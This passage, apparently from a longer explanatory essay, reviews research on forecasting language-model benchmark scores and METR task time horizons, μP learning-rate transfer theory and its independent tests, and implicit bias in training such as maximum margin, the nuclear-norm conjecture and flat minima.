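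Tests from 2026 give better results, partly because they measure something easier to predict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained using different methods for making limited text go further. All of them fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results. For five of the benchmarks, the result was an average accuracy, which smooths out the irregularities of individual tasks. On HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller models' accuracy was too close to chance to be useful, so the paper instead used the probability each model gave to a reference answer. That probability can improve long before a model can write a program that passes the tests.

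*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a study of models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, likewise found smoother trends in the probability of reference answers than in accuracy. Where those trends were clear, they gave the same best batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update) as the loss did. So the loss can be a good guide for choosing between training settings even when it can't usefully forecast a particular score.

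*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a condition, identical training data, that may reconcile the good results with the bad ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Lourie's reversals on CoQA came from comparing models with different data. An engineer who changes the mix of training text, as Marin did during its largest run, may therefore need a new curve to predict scores from loss.

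### Predicting a jump before it happens

Snell and colleagues attacked the hardest version of the problem. Given only models that score at chance, they tried to predict when larger ones would start to succeed. They described the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss and B is the score from guessing. The score is flat until the loss falls to E and then rises in a straight line, so the aim is to predict E.

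They relied on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and the more fine-tuning examples they get, the earlier they start. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve relating E to that amount, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

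They fitted the method to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value, the margin they had set for success. They then withheld the strongest of the small models to test how early the method could predict the jump. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the compute that the jump required (4.3 and 3.9 times less). On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it needed models trained with about half (1.9 and 2.3 times less).

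A margin of 0.1 is wide, because under the refitted Chinchilla formula a model trained with 10²² operations would need about eight times as much compute to lower its loss by that much. The method could not forecast that far ahead. Many of the predictions were much closer than the margin, so they still have some value. But the larger models already existed, and the researchers compared several versions of the curve on the same four tasks before choosing one, so the results partly reflect fitting to known outcomes rather than predicting new ones.

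Snell and colleagues also made one forecast whose outcome was not yet known. It concerned APPS, a set of programming problems that were too hard for all of Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. They predicted that a version trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast is specific enough to be proven wrong, but testing it would require training a very large model on data that is now out of date.

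The forecasts rely on an observed regularity whose mechanism is unknown. Snell and colleagues say they don't understand why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability jumps. In particular, they don't know whether it speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. If it brings out an existing ability, the method might work poorly for abilities that combine many skills, such as those an agent needs for a long project.

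### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a measure that needs no data on compute or loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits

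log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. With t in minutes, α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, for example, it is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 13 minutes.

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. If the trend had continued, three more doublings over the next 21 months would have brought the horizon to about 7.5 hours by November 2026. METR's update for that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The old trend correctly predicted growth, but its forecast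 was too low by a factor of three to four. A 3.6-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 10 each year, compared with about 3.3 for a 7-month doubling time.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published dated predictions based on the same trend. In January 2026 the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 60% chance that it would fall between roughly 15 and 40. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that 24 hours no longer seemed plausible and that a better guess was over 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the March one. The comparison is loose, because METR had moved to new, harder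 tasks, and Cotra had doubted that it could build tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date and the tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. November's 3.6 months is about 110 days, between January's two new figures. Horizons have clearly grown faster than the 2019–2025 average, but it is not clear that growth kept accelerating during 2026.

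Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for such uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

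But a tenfold increase in the human time a task takes does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR's statistical model does not use release dates. METR observed the exponential growth, but its method does not explain why that growth should continue.

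The trend may not apply to other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration on three measures of AI progress but noted that these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios depend on Naam's conversions between different measures, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But a gap that large is a good reason not to use METR's trend alone to forecast the length of the projects an AI system could complete in an ordinary workplace.

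## Infinite-width theory and the choice of learning rate

Before a large training run, engineers must choose a learning rate, the size of each training step. They can test many rates on a small model, but the best one can work badly on a large model. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained language models of three widths with a conventional setup and five learning rates. At width 128, the best rate was 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016). At width 2,048, that rate gave a loss of 7.25, which means the model had learned very little. The best rate at that width was 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), the lowest one tried, which gave a loss of 2.74.

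One solution is to fit a curve to the best learning rates for small models and extend it to larger ones, as engineers do for the loss. Theorists instead studied networks with infinitely wide layers to work out how the rate should change with width.

### Why infinite width makes things simpler

The input to a unit in a network is a sum over the n activations in the layer below:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

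The typical size of a sum of n independent random terms grows only as √n, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Engineers therefore start training with random weights of size about 1/√n, so that z has a typical size of about 1 at any width. At infinite width, theorists can describe a whole layer by a probability distribution and ignore the individual units. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which works well for a real container of gas. Many theorists believe that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, but nobody has yet made this idea precise or proved it.

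The infinite-width limit can be taken in more than one way, and the choice affects whether hidden activations change during training. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the n activations in its last hidden layer, multiplied by 1/√n, and training has to change this output by 1. If every activation changes by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by nδ/√n = δ√n, so δ needs to be only 1/√n. That is 0.01 with 10,000 units and zero at infinite width. If the multiplier is 1/n instead, the output changes by δ, so each activation has to change by about 1 at any width.

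### The neural tangent kernel

With the 1/√n multiplier, a very wide network can learn a task while its internal features barely move. Its output is then almost a linear function of its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for how much the output changes as each weight changes. The effect of training on one input x′ on the output for another input x depends on

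K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, compares the gradients of the network's output at two inputs. If the gradients are similar, correcting the output for one input also changes the output for the other. In the infinite-width limit, K stays fixed throughout training, so for squared-error loss and small steps theorists can solve training exactly, as a kind of linear regression.

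For networks that are close to linear in their weights, theorists can calculate the expected test error from the kernel and the statistics of the data, and the calculations match experiments closely. The theory also reproduces double descent, and recent evidence suggests that it roughly describes the fine-tuning of language models.

It does much worse on ordinary training, where it often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Suppose the right answer depends on only a few directions in data with thousands of dimensions. An ordinary network can learn features that pick out those directions, which a network with frozen features can't do.

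Both kinds of behaviour also occur in small networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. With a large output multiplier, the weights hardly moved even though the loss fell. With a small multiplier, they grew and clustered around the directions used by the three-unit network.

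By 2018 several groups had worked out the limit with the 1/n multiplier, in which features change, for networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended it to deep networks. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed, under certain assumptions, that if training neither stalls nor blows up at infinite width, the network ends up in either the frozen-feature limit or the feature-learning limit. Their maximal update parameterisation, or μP, sets starting weights and learning rates so that every layer can change as much as possible without blowing up.

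### Deriving the rule

Most language models train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A step therefore moves every weight by about η, however large or small the gradient is. The gradient for weight wᵢ is g·xᵢ, where g is how steeply the loss rises with z. Adam moves the weight in the opposite direction:

Δwᵢ ≈ −η · sign(g) · sign(xᵢ)

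If the same input comes up again, its z has shifted by

Δz = Σ Δwᵢxᵢ ≈ −η · sign(g) · Σ|xᵢ|

Because the update is aligned with the input, the terms all have the same sign and do not cancel. If the activations have a typical size of 1, z shifts by about ηn, so η must fall as 1/n to keep the shift the same at every width.

For example, suppose an engineer finds that 0.01 is the best rate at width 256. A step then shifts z by about 0.01 × 256 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the same rate would shift it by about 41. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.000625, brings the shift back to 2.56. The factor of 16 depends on the alignment assumption. If the updates were unrelated to the inputs, the shift would grow only as √n, and the engineer would need to divide the rate by 4, to 0.0025.

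μP treats other layers differently. The embedding table keeps the same rate at every width, because each token selects one row of the table and there is no sum over n terms. A single rate for the whole network therefore can't suit every layer. If it is low enough for the hidden layers of a wide model, the embeddings hardly learn.

The argument shows how to keep the size of the shift constant, but that doesn't guarantee that the same base rate will be best at every width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) call this a theoretical puzzle in *Tensor Programs V*, which extended μP to Adam. Tuning on a small model is useful only if the best rate settles down at a width where the loss is still improving, and they didn't know why it should. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) notes that earlier arguments for multi-layer networks were only heuristic. According to *Learning Rate Transfer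 for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof is by Hayou and covers only linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers.

### The first tests

Yang and colleagues tested the rules on several kinds of network. In a small image classifier with the usual setup, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also best at 8,192.

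"Tensor Programs V" tuned a language model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings on the small model took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The large model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published setup. Copying the settings without μP's rules made training diverge.

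The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used its settings to train the large one. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's training. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did better than the rerun on most of the tasks they highlighted. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, it scored 72.0% without examples, against 66.7% for the rerun. Overall it was about as good as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

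This comparison has several weaknesses. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake. The μP model also used more precise arithmetic, because it had often diverged at the lower precision used in the rerun. More fundamentally, Lingle points out that the experiment did not test whether the transferred settings were the best ones for the large model. They could have been far from optimal and still have beaten GPT-3's original settings.

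The 2022 paper presents the Adam rule and its tests together, so the rule counts as a prediction made in advance only for the tests that other people ran later.

### Independent tests

Lingle ran the missing check by training models at several learning rates, including large ones. The base rate in the table is the learning rate at width 128, and the rate for hidden layers falls from there as 1/n, where n is the width.

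| Width | Parameters | Loss at base rate 2⁻⁸ | Loss at 2⁻⁶ | Loss at 2⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 512 | 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 2,048 | 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 8,192 | 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

The same base rate was best in every row, but neighbouring rates differ by a factor of four and the last row is almost a tie. When Lingle tried rates closer together, the optimum drifted slightly. Fitting a parabola to the first and last rows suggests that the best base rate rose by a factor of about 2.4. The best actual rate would then have fallen by a factor of about 27 as the width grew 64-fold, compared with 64 under the 1/n rule and 8 under a 1/√n rule. This rough estimate favours 1/n.

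Transfer also worked in most of Lingle's variations on the basic setup. It failed when the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, had trainable multipliers, even though μP specifies a learning rate for them. It also failed with the usual scaling of attention scores, although the theory implies that this choice should make no difference in models like Lingle's. More precise arithmetic and averaging over several runs restored transfer in the second case, so the cause there was probably numerical.

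Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, ran a much larger test, with tens of thousands of models of up to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared μP with three other parameterisations, each with its own learning-rate rule for every type of layer. With Adam and rules that assume full alignment, the best base rate for μP was almost constant, changing only as n^(−0.06). With the rules for no alignment, the base rate had to fall roughly as n^(−0.6), slightly more than enough to make up for the missing factor of √n, so the predicted exponent was about right.

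Yang and colleagues had argued that μP should be the only parameterisation that allows transfer across widths, but Everett and colleagues also got good transfer from the standard one when they used a learning rate that falls as 1/n for hidden and output layers and a constant rate for the embedding layer. At the largest model size, the standard parameterisation reached a loss of 2.572, lower than μP's best of 2.590. Everett and colleagues think the 2022 comparison favoured μP because the μP model had separate rates for different layers and extra tuned multipliers, while the standard model had a single rate.

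### Extending the rule to deeper networks

μP was designed for changes in width, and the best rate can still move when engineers add layers. In a language model each layer adds its output to a running total:

h ← h + L^(−α) F(h)

where L is the number of layers and F(h) is the layer's output. If the outputs are unrelated, their sum grows as √L, which suggests α = 0.5. If they all point the same way, it grows as L, which suggests α = 1. Theorists disagreed about which was better. Yang and other collaborators preferred 0.5, and argued that no value would give true transfer across depth. Bordelon and colleagues found that 1 allowed better learning in very deep networks.

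Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two values of α in models with 2 to 128 layers. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable across depths. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, α = 1 reached the same loss as μP with 12% less compute at the best shape, and 34% less in a 179-layer model. The argument that depth transfer was impossible had been wrong. Dey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for choosing α = 1, that every layer then keeps learning nonlinear features. They say they developed this criterion in light of the strong experimental results, so it accommodates those results rather than predicting them.

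### Whether the recipe's success confirms the reasoning

The 1/n rule came from a claim about the alignment between weights and inputs, which researchers can measure directly. On Everett and colleagues' scale, 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment. In μP models, the output layer's alignment rose above 0.9 early in training and then fell to moderate values. Alignment in the feed-forward layers they measured never went above 0.8. Alignment also varied a lot during training, so it isn't the constant that the derivation assumes.

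Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They measured how much each training step changed a layer's output, as a fraction of that output. The theory assumes that the same fractional change in the weights has a larger effect in a wider layer. In their language models, this was true only briefly at the start of training, and then the effect was about the same at every width.

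The proposed cause of the failure is batch size. The derivation considers a single input, but a real training step averages over a batch, so updates from other tokens interfere. If the tokens are unrelated, the interference from each is smaller than the effect of a token's own update by a factor of √n, where n is the network's width, but the combined interference from B tokens grows as √B. With about a million tokens in a batch and a width of 2,048, the combined interference is about 23 times the effect of the token's own update. Early in training, the gradients for different tokens are similar, so the alignment is temporarily strong.

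Weight decay normally shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, and the weights eventually settle at a size where each step changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose a model becomes 16 times wider and μP cuts η to a sixteenth. If λ stays the same, the fractional change falls to a quarter, as intended under μP. In independent weight decay, the engineer multiplies λ by 16 to compensate, so the fractional change eventually returns to its value in the narrower model, undoing μP's reduction.

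According to μP's reasoning, keeping λ the same should work better. Kosson and colleagues found the opposite in models with up to a billion parameters, and several earlier groups had also needed independent weight decay for good transfer. Kosson and colleagues conclude that in long runs μP is useful mainly as an extra warm-up, which keeps steps small until the early alignment has faded. To test this, they replaced μP's scaling with a gradual, exponential increase in the learning rate. The best rate still transferred well, although μP was slightly more stable at high rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that recent research found μP's transfer works mainly early in training and needs changes to weight decay to last longer.

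Many of the successful tests, including Everett and colleagues' main experiments, used no weight decay. Kosson and colleagues' explanation for these successes is that, without decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so their fractional change no longer depends on the rate. Good transfer in such runs is therefore only weak evidence that the alignment argument holds throughout training.

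So the recipe has more support than the reasoning behind it. The theory gave a specific exponent that nobody had fitted to large models, and independent researchers found it nearly right across a wide range of sizes. The theory's description of the first steps of training also seems sound. But the claim that no other setup transfers was wrong, and the theory's account of the rest of training conflicts with direct measurements.

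Even with these problems, μP is one of the clearest practical successes of deep learning theory, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts it as evidence for a future "learning mechanics". The sceptical author of *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, later commented there that they had become "(slightly) more positive" about the field, mainly because of the work on feature-learning limits. They now credit that work with falsifiable predictions that held up in practice, but don't think μP itself matters for AI safety. μP helps engineers choose step sizes that keep training stable, but they can't use it to predict which features a model will learn or whether it will behave dangerously.

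## Implicit bias: which solution training will find

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways, and most of these solutions would do badly on new data. Training nevertheless tends to end at one that does well. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because nothing in the loss specifies it. A good theory of implicit bias would predict which solution training will reach.

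For a linear model, we can work out exactly which solution training will find. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it, and so do (5, 0) and (−95, 50). With squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 2. Training therefore ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution. The argument extends to any number of examples, but not to networks with several layers.

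### Networks that memorise random labels

From the 1980s, the dominant explanation of why models do well on new data came from statistical learning theory, which considers all the functions a kind of model can represent. If that collection is simple enough for the amount of training data, a function that fits the data probably doesn't fit it just by luck. One common measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the functions can match labels chosen by coin toss.

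If networks did well because their functions were simple in this sense, they would fail to fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. With the true labels, a network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 86% on new ones. They then replaced every label with a random one and kept all other settings the same. The network again reached 100% on the training photographs, but only 10% on new ones, the same as guessing. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long with random labels, and the experiment's result ended the field's optimism about the older approach.

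The same network and training method gave good results with true labels and useless ones with random labels, so a measure that ignores the labels can't explain the good results. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain them either. When Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and random cropping, accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86%. (Weight decay can still affect which solution training finds, by favouring parts of a network that get the same result with smaller weights.) *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that these methods generalise well even though their class of models isn't simple.

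Many theorists studied which solution training picks. But Zhang and colleagues had already found that knowing this may not be enough to judge how good the solution is. A linear method that always picks the smallest weights misclassified 1.2% of new handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, although the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

### Maximum margin

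Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training goes for linear classifiers. They assumed separable data, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on the correct side. A common loss for an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's score for the correct class, which is negative if the model is wrong. The loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing. Only their direction affects the classifications. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

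w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a score of at least 1. It points in the direction of maximum margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

This happens because an example with score m pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−m). An example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times harder than one with a score of 20, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter. Their pull also weakens as their scores rise, which is why the weights grow only as log t. The remainder's share of the weights shrinks slowly, since halving it requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Over the same period the loss falls about a thousandfold.

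Accuracy on held-out data may keep improving long after the model classifies every training example correctly. The loss on the same data should rise during this time, because growing weights make the model more confident in its remaining mistakes. An engineer who watches the held-out loss might therefore stop training too early.

Soudry and colleagues first checked the theory on a small artificial dataset whose maximum-margin direction they knew. The weights, loss and direction all changed at the predicted rates. They had already proved the result for this case, so the experiment could hardly have failed. They then ran a harder test on an image network trained on CIFAR-10, because the theorem doesn't cover that kind of network.

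| Epoch | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss | Size of last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.5 |

The weights grew roughly as predicted. A logarithmic curve through the first and last rows gives 20.2 at epoch 400 and 25.3 at epoch 2,000. The held-out loss also rose while the error fell. But the training loss fell about 67-fold between epochs 400 and 4,000, whereas the linear theory implies a tenfold fall. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training error at zero, the held-out error improved by only 0.02 percentage points, or about two photographs out of 10,000. This run is therefore very weak evidence that training past zero error helps. People already believed that it did, and Soudry and colleagues offered the theory partly to explain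 why, so this part was accommodation rather than prediction.

The theory also depends on the training algorithm. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, did not change the final direction. Computing each step from a random batch of examples didn't change it either, and some of the same researchers later proved this. Adam, however, still gave a different direction after two million epochs. Engineers mostly train language models with Adam, so the theorem doesn't identify the solution those models approach. In networks with several nonlinear layers, many solutions can also have the same maximum margin.

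### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues made a prediction precise enough for others to refute. They studied problems such as filling in a table of film ratings when most of the entries are missing. The rank of a table, or matrix, is the number of independent patterns that make it up. In a rank-1 matrix, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The singular values of a matrix measure the strength of its patterns, and their sum is the nuclear norm.

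Writing the matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, and training both factors is the same as training a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed that gradient descent from small starting weights filled in missing entries well, even when nothing limited the rank. They conjectured that as the step size and starting weights shrink towards zero, training converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, provided it converges to a solution.

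Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for a special case, in which the measurement matrices give the same product in either order. They also tested it on a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems with 3 × 3 matrices, and found no deviation larger than numerical error could explain. Results on larger problems fit the conjecture less closely. On about 100,000 real film ratings, gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6% above the minimum of 8,391. It predicted held-out ratings better than the minimum-norm solution did, with an error of 0.263 compared with 0.288. They acknowledged that the gaps in some of their experiments might mean the conjecture needed weakening.

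Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, looked at where such gaps appear. They trained on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. When they supplied many entries, gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimisation gave the same answer. When they supplied few entries, gradient descent found solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a version of rank that counts weak patterns only partly. This effect was stronger in networks with three layers than in networks with two.

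Arora and colleagues also derived that, in a product of N matrices, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N), other things being equal. With two factors, a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than one of 1, and with three factors, about 460 times more slowly. Strong patterns therefore develop while weak ones stay near zero. The researchers suspected that no norm could describe the outcome.

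### A two-by-two counterexample

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved this suspicion correct using a 2×2 matrix. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, a, is unknown. The nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(a² + 4), so the conjecture implies that a should be 0.

Call the rows of the matrix (a, b) and (c, d), where a is the unknown entry and training brings b and c close to 1 and d close to 0. The determinant is ad − bc. In the idealised training that Razin and Cohen analyse, the determinant never changes sign, because a singular value changes more and more slowly as it nears zero and never reaches it. If the determinant starts positive, ad must stay larger than bc. Once b and c are close to 1, a has to exceed about 10 when d is 0.1, and about 100 when d is 0.01.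 If d is negative, a is equally large but negative. As the fit to the known entries improves, the magnitude of a therefore grows without limit.

At a = 100, the nuclear norm is about 100, although the minimum is 2. But the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is almost rank 1. Every norm grows without bound as a increases. With common random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, and making the weights smaller doesn't change its sign. Razin and Cohen ran ordinary gradient descent and saw the free entry grow as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more factors.

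This example doesn't strictly refute the conjecture, which assumes that training settles on a finite matrix. But the disagreement remains when the solution is finite. If the known entry is 0.01 instead of 0 and the determinant is positive, a must be at least 100 in any exact fit, while the nuclear norm is smallest at a = 0.01.

### Adding one component at a time

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that satisfies all the conjecture's conditions. It is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with three known entries above the diagonal, one equal to 1 and two equal to 100. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. Training from tiny weights instead converges to the multiplication table of the numbers 1, 100, 1 and 100, which has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

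The 150,000 problems in the earlier search included nothing like Razin and Cohen's example. They were all 3 × 3, with known values between −1 and 1. The search also discarded any problem without a positive semidefinite solution (one with no negative eigenvalues), which excluded their example. Because the problems were so similar, the large number of successes was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Li and colleagues argue that training from tiny weights works like a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. It first looks for a rank-1 matrix that fits the data. If errors remain, it adds a second component and adjusts both, and it continues until the fit is exact. When every entry is known, a component of final size μ grows from a starting size α at a rate of about 2μ, so it appears at time

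log(1/α) / (2μ)

With α at one millionth, components of size 4, 2 and 1 would appear at times of about 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9. Li and colleagues also compared training to the greedy procedure on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries known. The smaller the starting weights, the more closely training followed the greedy path.

This account grew out of earlier evidence for low rank, so it was partly fitted to that evidence. The 4 × 4 result was new, because Li and colleagues used their theory to construct it. The equivalence relies on technical assumptions, and the greedy procedure is a heuristic for finding low rank. All these results concern networks without nonlinear functions, but Razin and Cohen found a similar preference for low rank in experiments on tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. They think a suitable definition of rank for modern networks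 may be key to explaining why these networks generalise.

### Flat minima

The idea of flat minima concerns how well a solution will do on new data, whereas theories of margin and rank describe where training ends up. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima. An informal argument for this is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the training loss at distance x from a minimum is ½hx², a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature h is 100, but only by 0.005 when h is 1.

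Interest in flat minima grew after Keskar and colleagues observed that larger training batches tended to produce sharper minima and larger errors on new data, as *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The natural prediction is that among networks that fit the training data equally well, those at flatter minima should do better on new data.

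But simple measures of sharpness can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and the correct answer is x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs, but for a training input of 1, the largest curvature of the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues used rescaling of this kind to make good networks look arbitrarily sharp. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that all exact solutions have the same curvature, so flatness can't separate the good ones from the bad.

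Early studies usually tested such measures on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image networks, systematically varying the training settings, and compared over 40 measures. Some failed surprisingly, while others looked promising. Those based on sharpness correlated most strongly with performance on new data, according to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*.

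A high average correlation can hide consistent failures. For example, a measure might correctly rank networks that differ in learning rate but always get the order wrong for networks that differ in depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from those in Jiang's study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental condition. The results were better on one of the two image collections, where some measures held up in about 90% of conditions. So flatness can be a useful indicator under some conditions, but these reversals are evidence against it being a general cause of good performance.

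Adjusting for rescaling didn't make the prediction hold. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that Andriushchenko and colleagues, in 2023, used versions of sharpness that rescaling can't change and still found no notable correlation with good generalisation. It also suggests that a correlation sometimes appears because, in some models, the flattest solution is also the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Flatness might then accompany good performance without causing it.

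Some researchers have responded to the failures of older definitions of flatness by proposing new ones. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, measure roughly how many directions have substantial curvature, instead of the total or largest curvature. They prove that, under certain conditions, including that the network's confidence matches its accuracy, this measure gives the expected gap between training and test loss for large datasets. They also report that it gave more robust estimates than other measures in their experiments. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another definition and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but also notes earlier work that found maximally flat models that generalise badly. The evidence for both definitions would be more convincing if they were fixed in advance and then tested on networks that other people trained later.

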